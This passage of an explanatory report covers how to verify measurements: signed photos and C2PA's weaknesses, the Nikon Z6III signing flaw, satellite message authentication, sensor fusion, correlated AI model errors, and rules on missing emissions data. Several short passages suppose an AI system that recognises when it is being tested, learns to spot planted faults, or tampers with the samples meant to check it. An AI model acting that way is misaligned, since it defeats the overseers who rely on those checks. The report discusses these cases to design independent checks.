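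A picture editor who sees a green result knows which certified device or program signed the file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers. The other details may still be wrong. Canon warns, for example, that the capture time in its signed records comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the actual time.

### What the April 2026 analysis found

Security researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency have examined the standard in detail. Their paper, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), finds that the standard makes only two security claims. A validator (a program that checks manifests) should be able to detect tampering with the signed record. It should also detect changes to the file, except in an "exclusion range" that the signer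 left out of the hash.

They argue that any such system needs three more guarantees:

- The camera and the validator should agree on the timestamp.
- Two validators that use the same version of the standard and the same list of trusted signers should reach the same verdict on a file.
- A change to any bit of the file should be detectable, with no exclusions.

The exclusion range exists for privacy. It lets a photographer delete the location from a picture without breaking the signature, but it also lets someone replace the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location there, and when the researchers substituted a false one, a validator that had passed C2PA's conformance programme displayed it without a warning. They suggest putting extra signatures on the removable parts instead.

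Timestamps have a similar weakness. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. For example, someone could photograph a flood in 2025 and give the image a new timestamp during a flood in 2026. The validator would then display the later date for a genuine image with a genuine signature.

Records can also fail validation without any tampering. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

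The researchers conclude that the standard achieves none of the five goals. That verdict may be too harsh for a newsroom deciding whether to use it, because the argument that covers all five goals depends on an attacker who has a compromised key. Validators may accept such a key because the standard doesn't require them to check whether it has been revoked. An attacker without one still can't alter the protected pixels undetected. The researchers' advice not to rely on C2PA yet for court evidence or financial disclosures is still sensible, since those are the cases in which someone might make the effort to get a key. Version 2.3, released in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

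### The Nikon Z6III

Forgers may not need to steal a key. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign pictures in the C2PA format, mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack found that one of the camera's ordinary functions would accept a picture from elsewhere and sign the result. This bypassed the camera's cryptography without breaking it, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

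The signature on the pug image was mathematically valid, Nikon had issued the certificate, and the camera was running Nikon's own firmware. Attestation would presumably have confirmed all of this, because the flaw was in the approved firmware.

Nikon then told users that it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains why false pictures could still pass. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available validators, which Nikon doesn't control, also didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed.

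The problem lasted well into the following year. Golaszewski and colleagues gave the signed AI picture to two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Adobe's found the signature valid, the other found it invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. The standard permits the check only as an online query about a single certificate, which could show whoever answers it which camera's pictures someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues think a downloadable list of all revoked certificates would be more private, because everyone would fetch the same list and a request for it would reveal nothing about any one picture.

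Revocation also invalidated the credentials on honest owners' pictures from those first days. A trusted timestamp can usually limit that damage. If a key leaks in June, a picture with a reliable timestamp from May is still good evidence. But the Z6III had the flaw from the day the service started, so timestamps could not separate the true pictures from the false ones.

The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to the enthusiasts' site Nikon Rumors in *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon issued new firmware for the camera that October, but the changes listed in the site's *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) do not include a repair to the signing function or the return of the service.

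### Signed messages from navigation satellites

Navigation satellites broadcast to everyone, so they can't answer a random number from a receiver. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, instead authenticates the messages in which its satellites broadcast their orbits and clock corrections. The EU declared this service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational in July 2025.

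A full signature on every message would take up too much of a very slow data link, so the satellite sends a short tag calculated with a secret key and reveals the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message and tag until the key arrives, then uses the key to check that the tag matches the message. A forger would have needed the key before the satellite released it.

The receiver also has to know that the key itself came from Galileo. The operators calculate a long series of keys in advance, each by hashing the one before, and use them in reverse order. When a new key arrives, the receiver hashes it and compares the result with the key it already has. Working out the next key from a known one would mean reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. An ordinary digital signature authenticates the first key used.

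This works only if the receiver already has roughly the right time from some other source. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a correct tag, and a receiver whose clock is several minutes slow could accept the forgery as new.

OSNMA stops the easiest kind of spoofing, in which someone invents the satellite's messages, for receivers that check its authentication tags. But it authenticates only what the satellite transmitted, and a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. A spoofer can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late, and every tag will still be correct. To catch this, a receiver needs other evidence, such as a jump in its clock or a disagreement with the aircraft's inertial system. OSNMA does nothing against jamming and does not help receivers that use only GPS.

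### A genuine sensor before a false scene

A genuine sensor with an uncompromised key and faultless software can still be pointed at something misleading. The simplest case is a camera photographing a screen, which security researchers call the "analog hole". If the thermometer in Paris had signed its readings, the signature on 21.9 °C would have been valid, and the air around the sensor probably was that warm.

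A signature is no evidence of whether someone has manipulated the quantity being measured, because a signing thermometer produces a valid signature whether or not someone heats it. Noori and Shepherd explicitly exclude such manipulation from the scope of their design.

Device makers can block some of the easier tricks. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that a camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject and not an image on a screen. But this check would not catch a staged accident or a street dressed to look like another city, because both are three-dimensional. There is no obvious equivalent check for temperature, since a hair dryer really does warm the air around a sensor. It takes a comparison with other instruments to show whether a reading describes the whole airport or only the few centimetres around the sensor.

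Signing makes stored readings harder to alter, so it may also lead some cheats to tamper with what reaches the sensor instead, as the officials in Xi'an did.

### What signing costs

A signed photograph can be dangerous to the person who took it. The certificate may link the photograph to one camera, and so to every other picture from that camera, and the manifest may include the place and time. A photographer documenting police violence may want to prove that a picture is real without the police learning who took it. Checking a picture can also expose whoever checks it. Loth and colleagues therefore designed their app to verify manifests on the phone, but if it finds no manifest, it sends the image to an outside service to look for hidden watermarks.

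Signing often costs money as well. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that owners of certain Sony cameras need a licence at $24.99 a year, plus a free or paid subscription to the verification service, which opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. Canon (2026) announced a system in May for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It initially supports two camera models, and the signing function requires paid activation.

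For small sensors, electricity may matter more than fees. In the accelerometer prototype, the security circuits raised the estimated power use from 118 to 368 milliwatts. A 10 watt-hour battery, with about the capacity of a phone's, would run the unprotected version for 85 hours and the protected one for 27. Noori and Shepherd built the prototype on a reprogrammable chip, and a purpose-built one would use less power. A weather station could also save power by switching to a low-power mode between readings. Still, a maker of cheap sensors has little reason to spend anything on this protection unless customers ask for it.

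The buyer also depends on the manufacturer for as long as the readings matter. Nikon requires photographers to register with its cloud service before their cameras can sign photos, and warns that the service may not be available in some countries. A maker can raise its prices, let certificates expire or go out of business while the instrument still works. It also has a conflict of interest in disputes about its own product. If an airline blames a sensor for an accident, the company that made the sensor may be the one that decides which keys count as genuine. A neutral body could issue the certificates, as national laboratories do for calibrations, but it would need funding.

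An institution that refuses unsigned data avoids some forgeries but loses many genuine observations, including those from most personal weather stations, which presumably can't sign their data. If it accepts unsigned data, one person with a computer can fake readings from a thousand such stations.

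## Checking whether a reading is true

A valid signature on a reading of 22 °C shows which thermometer recorded it, but not that the temperature was actually 22 °C. Checking that requires comparing the reading with other evidence. The obvious choice is readings from other thermometers, and computer scientists have worked out how much we can conclude from a group of them when some may be wrong.

### Combining thermometers that disagree

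Suppose three thermometers stand in the same field and at most one is faulty. Each has a margin of error of half a degree, so their readings give ranges of 17.5–18.5 °C, 17.8–18.8 °C and 21.5–22.5 °C. Averaging the three midpoints is the wrong approach because the result, 19.4 °C, lies outside every range.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a better rule. Each thermometer reports a range, and a working thermometer's range contains the true temperature. If at most *f* of *n* thermometers are faulty, then at least *n* − *f* of the ranges contain the true temperature. The answer therefore runs from the lowest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* ranges to the highest such value.

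Here *n* − *f* is 2. A program can find the answer by moving up the scale, adding one to a count where a range begins and subtracting one where a range ends. The count reaches two at 17.8, drops to one after 18.5 and never reaches two again, so the temperature is between 17.8 and 18.5 °C. The warm thermometer's range doesn't overlap the answer, so that thermometer must be faulty.

The rule also works for stations several kilometres apart, like those around the Paris airport, but their ranges would have to be wider than half a degree each way because the actual air temperature varies from place to place.

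In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a computer to check the proof that the fusion interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds whenever no more than *f* sensors are faulty, however few sensors there are, but the interval may be too wide to use. If one thermometer reads 17.5–18.5 °C, another reads 21.5–22.5 °C, and one of them may be faulty, the interval runs from 17.5 to 22.5 °C.

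The condition

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

prevents this. It requires three sensors to tolerate one fault and five to tolerate two. The answer is then never wider than the widest range that any of the sensors reports.

Even that may not help if the widest range comes from the faulty sensor. Suppose two working thermometers give 17.5–18.5 and 18.3–19.3 °C, and a faulty one gives 0–40 °C. The answer is 17.5–19.3 °C, which is wider than the range of either working thermometer. Marzullo showed that this can't happen when fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, so tolerating one such fault takes four thermometers. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) reports a consistent result from simulations of ten sensors, in which Marzullo's method performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

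The answer can also jump. If the warm thermometer slowly drifts down until its range starts at 18.8 °C, it touches the range of a working thermometer, and the top of the answer jumps from 18.5 to 18.8 °C. Rushby warns that a larger jump of this kind could jolt a machine that acts on the result. He describes a later method, by Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier, that avoids jumps but gives a slightly wider answer, which is 17.8–18.8 °C for the original three thermometers.

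A program that receives a range also needs a rule for acting on it. Marzullo's example is a pressure valve, which should open if any value in the range is above the safe limit, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. A road authority could send out salt trucks if any part of the temperature range is below freezing.

The method depends on choosing *f* correctly. If someone heats two of the three thermometers so that they give 21.5–22.5 and 21.8–22.8 °C, the method puts the temperature at 21.8–22.5 °C and identifies the accurate thermometer as the faulty one. Consistent false data can defeat this check, as they can the checks on a power grid.

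### Failures with a shared cause

Marzullo's method assumes that sensors fail independently, which can be false even when nobody tampers with them. Engineers usually use the term "common cause failure", though "common-mode failure" is also used in this subject. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of having spare components. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) add in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that a common cause failure requires a coupling mechanism as well as a cause. If a flood disables two sensors in the same basement, for example, the flood is the cause and their shared location is the coupling mechanism.

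The usual way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. It divides each sensor's failures into a share, β, that affects all the sensors at once and a remainder that affects only that sensor.

Suppose each of two sensors fails with probability 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared. A shared failure then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each sensor also fails separately with probability 0.009, and both do so together with probability 0.009², or about 0.00008. The chance of losing both is

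0.001 + 0.00008 ≈ 0.0011

An engineer who assumed independence would have calculated 0.01² = 0.0001, which is about eleven times too low. More sensors of the same type barely help:

| Number of sensors | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Three | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| Four | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 |

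Reducing the proportion of failures that are shared is far more useful. If only a hundredth of failures were shared, the probability of two sensors both failing would be about 0.0002. An operator could work towards that by buying the second sensor from another manufacturer, choosing one that uses a different physical principle, or having the two calibrated by different laboratories.

Nobody knows β very well. With the figures above, an operator would expect to see one joint failure in about 900 trials, so most operators have to rely on experience from elsewhere. The nuclear industry has more of this experience than most industries, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that the potential for common-cause failure often adds substantially to the risk from a deficiency at a plant.

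### AI models as second opinions

The same calculation applies to institutions whose AI systems share a supplier or dataset. If a port, a customs office and an insurer all use AI systems built on one company's model to decide whether a container's temperature log is credible, a blind spot in that model can cause the same error in all three, so three approvals are little better evidence than one. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

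Switching to another supplier helps only if its model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

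Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An institution that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than it expects.

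Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models that are now old, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to predict the outcomes of 568 questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors always rose and fell together. When three sources have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

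√((1 + 2*r*) / 3)

With *r* = 0.77 the typical error falls by only 8 per cent. Three independent sources would reduce it by 42 per cent.

Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but some of this correlation would appear even among perfect forecasters. If three of them each gave a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, all three would have exactly the same error. The comparison is fair only if the human figures come from equally unpredictable questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often agree without influencing each other. The 33 per cent baseline in Kim and colleagues' study has a similar weakness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

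The reason for a shared error hardly matters, though, to an institution that wants a second opinion. If both models misread the container's log because it is a hard case, the second model still hasn't caught the first one's mistake. The studies' main limit here is that they cover exam questions and forecasts, not sensor readings. An institution can find out how much its own models' errors overlap only by testing them on cases where it already knows the truth.

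### Correcting a model with a few measurements

A model can also be useful when it is wrong, if someone measures how wrong it is. Suppose a water agency wants to know the average snow depth in a mountain basin. Its model uses satellite images to estimate the depth on a million plots, and the agency can afford to send surveyors to 100 of them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two. The agency averages the model's predictions, then adds the average error that the surveyors find:

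estimate = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted)

If the predictions average 62 cm and the surveyors find, on average, 4 cm less snow than predicted, the estimate is 58 cm. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula. The newer work extends it to many other quantities and requires no assumptions about how the model works.

The gain comes from the size of the errors. Suppose that snow depth varies between plots with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the model's errors vary with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The standard error, which is the typical error of the estimated average, is then

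√(3²/100 + 10²/1,000,000) ≈ 0.3 cm

The second term accounts for the limited number of predictions. It assumes they vary about as much as the snow does, and it is negligible here. The 100 measurements alone would give 10/√100 = 1.0 cm. To reach 0.3 cm without the model, the surveyors would have to visit about 1,100 plots.

In practice, the method reduces the amount of checking by less than in this example. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on real data, including an estimate of how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They needed 21 checked parcels of land to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the model. Across six such problems, the method reduced the number of checked cases by 15 to 60 per cent. When the researchers treated the predictions as if they were measurements, the resulting range did not contain the true value in any application.

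A poor model can make the estimate worse. If the snow model's errors had a standard deviation of 15 cm, the standard error would be 1.5 cm, and the agency would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by automatically setting the weight given to the predictions.

The surveyed plots have to be a random sample. If surveyors visit only plots near roads, where the model is just 1 cm too high, the estimate will be 61 cm instead of 58. The stated standard error may still be 0.3 cm, so the agency would be confident in an estimate that is off by 3 cm, ten times the standard error.

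The sample also has to be independent of the model. If developers trained the model on the same 100 plots, its estimates might match the measured depths there almost exactly but still be 4 cm too high everywhere else, and the correction would be close to zero. An AI system could cause the same failure if it could choose the plots, learn of them in advance or edit the surveyors' notes.

Even a perfect sample goes out of date. Suppose warm weather makes the snow denser in March but the model's images look the same as before, so its estimates become 9 cm too high. An agency that kept using the January correction would be wrong by 5 cm. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) concludes that the most dangerous changes are those that the model's inputs don't reveal. In its air-quality example, the share of true values inside the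 model's stated ranges dropped within weeks of the model's first use and stayed low.

A few spot checks may not catch such a change in time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When 2.5 per cent of outcomes changed but the inputs did not, a monitor with 2,000 probes detected the change only 11.3 per cent of the time. Some versions of prediction-powered inference can handle certain kinds of change, but their users need to know what has changed. The only remedy for a hidden change is to have the surveyors measure again.

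The correction also applies only to the average, not to any single prediction. The water agency can use it to plan its reservoirs, but a village below a steep slope still needs someone to measure that slope.

### Diesel cars outside the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the controls did much less. Testing a random sample of cars, however large, would not have exposed this if every test had taken place in a laboratory.

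The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. Portable instruments in each car measured its exhaust over several routes (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were not simply reading high.

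The measurements showed the discrepancy but not its cause. Any car can pollute more on a steep hill than in a laboratory, and ICCT (2014) soon published a wider study of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips to examine such differences. Follow-up work by California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency established that Volkswagen had written software to beat the test. The federal agency formally accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted it.

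The university's project was cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387, or roughly $23,000 per car, after a proposed budget of about $193,662 with several options. The team acknowledged in later slides (West Virginia University, 2019) that serendipity "played a major role" in the project.

The road test worked because it measured the same gas as the official test, under conditions the software didn't recognise as a test. If Volkswagen had known about the project, it could have tried to make the software recognise the road test too. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested presents the same problem, so inspectors need to vary where and when they check and what equipment they use.

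### Economic growth and night-time light

Satellites can check figures that a government would prefer to keep private. Streets, shops and factories give off more light as an economy grows, and a government that exaggerates its growth can't easily produce the light to match. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported gross domestic product (GDP) with the light that satellites recorded at night.

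"How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?", a paper by Luis Martínez, compares reported GDP with night-time light measured by satellite. For the same increase in light, reported GDP rises more in autocracies than in democracies, even after allowing for many differences between the countries. The results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so an autocracy with true growth of 3 per cent would report about 4 per cent.

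Exaggeration explains some of the evidence better than the possibility that autocracies simply have economies that produce less light. The gap is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that autocracies don't inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade. They exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside the government can verify.

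Night lights are still weaker evidence than the exhaust measurements, because the portable instruments measured the gas that Volkswagen had to report, while light is only a stand-in for economic output. *Convergence of Economic Growth and the Great Recession* (2016) warns that growth estimates from night lights depend strongly on which countries and years a researcher includes, and can be misleading. A mismatch can also have causes other than government exaggeration. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) cites Burundi, where official figures showed the economy shrinking by 0.3 per cent a year from 1992 to 2006 while the satellite data implied growth of 2.9 per cent. Poor record-keeping seems a likelier explanation there than exaggeration.

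Testing such an indicator on known frauds can build confidence in it. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) does this for cities, comparing a measure based on night lights with documented cases in which local officials falsified GDP. But the indicator may stop working once officials know about it. If a ministry promoted mayors for brighter cities, for example, some mayors would keep unneeded lights on.

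### Who checks the checkers

An institution with more readings than its staff can check will be tempted to have an AI system audit them. Kim and colleagues show that when one model marks another's answers, it counts a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore tends to overrate models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

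Suppose an AI auditor judges 80 of 100 container logs correctly and a weaker AI inspector judges 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the auditor will approve 55 + 9 = 64 of the inspector's judgements, which overstates the inspector's true score of 60. If they had given the same wrong answer on only 5, the auditor would have approved 60, which matches the true score. Further checking by the auditor can't reveal the error, because the auditor can't identify which of its own answers are wrong.

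A second AI auditor would also need checking, so the series of checks has to end with a comparison that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. For physical quantities, a person can make that comparison by bringing a calibrated instrument to the site. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each pairing of AI judge and model against known answers.

An institution could have people recheck a random sample of the auditor's decisions, then use the results to correct its overall figures, as the water agency corrected the snow model. It could also plant faults. A technician might set 60 thermometers to read 2 °C too high and see how many the auditor reports. If the auditor reports all 60, the institution can be 95 per cent confident that the auditor misses fewer than about 5 per cent of faults like those.

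The restriction in the last three words matters because a constant 2 °C error is easy to recognise, but deliberate fraud may not be. An auditor might also learn to recognise planted faults, much as Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory. Rechecking by people wouldn't help much with the hardest cases in Christiano's scenario, in which they look directly at the evidence and still can't tell whether anything is wrong.

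### A small stock of instruments that people read

Having a person read an instrument is useful because the reading can inform a decision without passing through the systems it is meant to check, not because people are more accurate than data loggers. A thermometer with a digital display will do, as long as it isn't connected to a network. The technician should write its reading on paper before looking at the station's, so that the station's reading doesn't influence what they write. The check is no longer independent if the technician enters the number on a tablet whose software "corrects" unusual values, or if an AI system decides which stations to visit.

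There seems to be no published estimate of what a stock of reference instruments would cost, but an invented budget gives a sense of scale. Suppose a weather service has 1,000 automatic stations and visits 100 of them, chosen at random, each year. At $600 per visit for pay and travel, the visits cost $60,000 a year. Ten portable reference thermometers cost $10,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to recalibrate. After the first year, the service would spend $63,000 annually, or $63 per station, nearly all of it on pay and travel.

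The visits would measure the network's average error well. If the differences between stations and reference thermometers have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, then 100 visits give their average to within 0.5/√100 = 0.05 °C. The reference thermometers have errors as well. If one laboratory calibrated all ten with a shared standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C, the total is

√(0.05² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.11 °C

Doubling the number of visits would hardly change that figure. If the service instead sent half of the thermometers to a second laboratory, the figure would fall to about 0.09 °C, and a disagreement between the laboratories would reveal an error that more visits could not.

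The same visits would probably detect widespread fraud but miss a single case. If 30 of the 1,000 stations gave false readings, the technicians would have about a 96 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them during the year. If only one station did, they would have a 10 per cent chance. A dishonest bettor needs to tamper with only one station for a few minutes, so annual visits would not have stopped the spikes in Paris. The service could also make unannounced visits to the stations that the most money depends on, but it should leave those results out of the network average because it didn't choose those stations at random.

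## Rules that oblige institutions to keep measuring

In the hypothetical weather network, reference checks cost $63 per station per year. A ministry trying to save money might still cancel them, because it pays for the checks and most of the people whom worse data would harm live elsewhere.

### Why measurement is underfunded

Suppose a weather balloon station in a small country costs $400,000 a year to run. Its readings are worth $50,000 a year to that country and $10,000 to each of a hundred others. The total benefit is $1.05 million, so the world is better off with the station, but the country that pays for it loses $350,000 a year.

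A good forecast model makes a weather station easier to close, because the closure seems to have little effect. The model estimates the missing values, and forecasts are improving anyway. A five-day forecast is now as accurate as a three-day forecast was 20 years ago, according to *WMO seeks to mobilise $100 mn to finance global weather, climate, water* (2026), a report from the Emirates news agency WAM. If better models cut a weather service's errors by 3 per cent in a year and closed stations add 2 per cent, errors still fall by about 1 per cent (0.97 × 1.02 ≈ 0.99), and the official who closed the stations can truthfully report the best forecasts ever.

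### The global observing network

The World Meteorological Organization sets a compulsory minimum of observation through its Global Basic Observing Network (GBON). Members must keep surface stations no more than 200 km apart that report pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where relevant, snow depth every hour. This is an obligation ("shall maintain"), while a spacing of 100 km is a recommendation ("should"), according to the text reproduced on the website of EUCOS, the joint observing programme of European weather services.

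The compulsory part requires only one station for each 200 km by 200 km area (40,000 km²). That comes to about 15 stations for Madagascar and 9 for Germany, though Germany has far more. But WMO can't fine a country that falls short, and many of its poorest members can't afford to comply.

According to WMO's baseline assessment, cited in SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), only 9 per cent of the required surface stations and 13 per cent of the required balloon stations in the least developed countries and small island states report to the standard. In 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations are reporting. An older network of climate stations in the Pacific does better, but GCOS (2026), the programme that coordinates climate observations, counted only 246 of the 480 monthly reports it expected from 40 stations between April 2025 and March 2026.

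SOFF, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, is a fund that WMO and two other UN agencies created to pay for the missing stations. By April 2026 twelve donors had pledged about $153 million, and the fund had approved $126 million for work in 23 countries. By the end of 2025, however, it had installed or repaired only three surface stations and no balloon stations. Its target is 55 surface stations in a first phase that now runs to June 2027. Many of the delays have practical causes. Crews in the Solomon Islands had to clear unexploded bombs from the Second World War, and a site in Mozambique turned out to be in the shadow of a 15-metre building.

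Once a station works, SOFF plans to pay, on average, 75 per cent of its running costs each year, after WMO has verified that its data arrived. This moves much of the cost from the host country to donors who also benefit, and it pays for readings instead of equipment. No station had received such a payment by the end of 2025. The design will need some protection against fraud, because a station could send copied forecast values on schedule, and these would score very well in an automated comparison with a forecast.

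Donors have a selfish reason to pay for observations in other regions. Experiments at the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, indicate that more observations could cut forecast errors by over 30 per cent in Africa and up to 20 per cent in the Pacific. In WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026), the centre's head, Florian Pappenberger, says that missing observations in those regions also make European forecasts worse. SOFF uses the experiments to raise money but doesn't give a figure for the European gain, which a European finance minister would want to see.

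Even the coordination of measurements lacks secure funding. In *GCOS Statement to COP30-SBSTA63*, Fischer told governments at the 2025 climate summit that the GCOS secretariat will close after 2027 unless it gets new money. *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026) reports that US funding gaps threaten climate monitoring and that negotiators at the next summit agreed on the need to maintain and expand it, though such an agreement does not provide the money.

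### A rule that makes lost data expensive

A regulator can also keep an instrument running by penalizing its owner for the hours when it doesn't work. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this to power plants that have to monitor the sulphur dioxide in their exhaust, under Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. When a monitor fails, the plant must still report a value for every missing hour, and the method for calculating that value gets harsher as the monitor's record gets worse.

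That record is the monitor's "availability", the share of the plant's operating hours for which the monitor produced quality-assured data, normally calculated over the latest 8,760 operating hours. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, sets out four tiers of availability in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. If availability is at least 95 per cent, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hour before and the hour after. Between 90 and 95 per cent, it may do so only for gaps of up to 8 hours. For longer gaps or lower availability, the rules require higher substitute values.

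Suppose a plant's monitor has a 30-hour gap in its data and read 200 parts per million (ppm) just before and just after. If that concentration amounts to one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour, the plant probably emitted about 30 tons during the gap. Suppose also that over the last 720 valid hours the 90th percentile was 250 ppm, the 95th was 280 ppm and the highest reading was 400 ppm. The "maximum potential concentration", a worst case that depends largely on the fuel, is 2,000 ppm.

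| Monitor availability | What the plant must report for the 30-hour gap | In this example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher | 250 ppm | 37.5 tons |
| 90% to just under 95% | The 95th percentile, or the before-and-after average if that is higher | 280 ppm | 42 tons |
| 80% to just under 90% | The highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 400 ppm | 60 tons |
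| Below 80% | The maximum potential concentration | 2,000 ppm | 300 tons |

For moisture in the exhaust, the rules usually substitute low values rather than high ones, because assuming drier gas raises the calculated emissions. A plant can avoid substitution by running a certified backup monitor (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), so owners have a reason to buy one.

A regulator could instead accept a model's best estimate for every gap. In the example, that would be 200 ppm, or 30 tons, which is closer to the truth than any value in the table. If monitors broke down at random and repairs always took the same time, best estimates would also give the most accurate annual total.

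But the owner decides how fast to repair the monitor. If an overnight repair costs $5,000 and the estimate is as favorable to the plant as a reading, the owner saves money by waiting. The owner may also know about a change that the model doesn't account for. If the equipment that removes sulphur fails while the monitor is down and the true concentration rises to 2,000 ppm, the plant emits 300 tons, but the estimate is still 30 tons.

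The 90th percentile gives only 37.5 tons in that case, so a moderately harsh substitute value doesn't solve the problem either. Part 75 addresses the problem separately in § 75.34, which requires a plant with such equipment either to keep records showing that the equipment worked properly during the gap or to report a maximum value.

Part 75 does use best estimates where the owner has little to gain from them. A plant with a good record fills a short gap in its nitrogen oxide data with the average from the last 2,160 valid hours at a similar power output. This average is a simple predictive model, like the emission models that some plants may use instead of an analyser, but the owner can rely on it for at most a day before the harsher values apply.

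The financial penalty depends on the price of pollution allowances. Under the US acid-rain programme, a plant must give up one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it reports. Reporting 300 tons instead of 30 would cost an extra $54,000 at $200 an allowance, but only $27 at 10 cents. Allowances have sold for less than a dollar in government auctions for years, so although the tiers are unchanged, most of their financial penalty for sulphur dioxide has disappeared. They matter more where a plant is close to a legal limit or where allowances are scarce.

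Harsh substitute values also make the historical record less accurate. A researcher studying acid rain who added up the reported tons would overstate emissions, unless they left out the substitutes or replaced them with neutral estimates. The EPA's public data therefore mark which hourly values are measured and which are substitutes.

### Meters and scales

Legal metrology, the law of measuring instruments, has dealt for longer with owners who gain from a wrong reading. It covers instruments such as shop scales, fuel pumps and electricity meters, whose readings determine what people pay.

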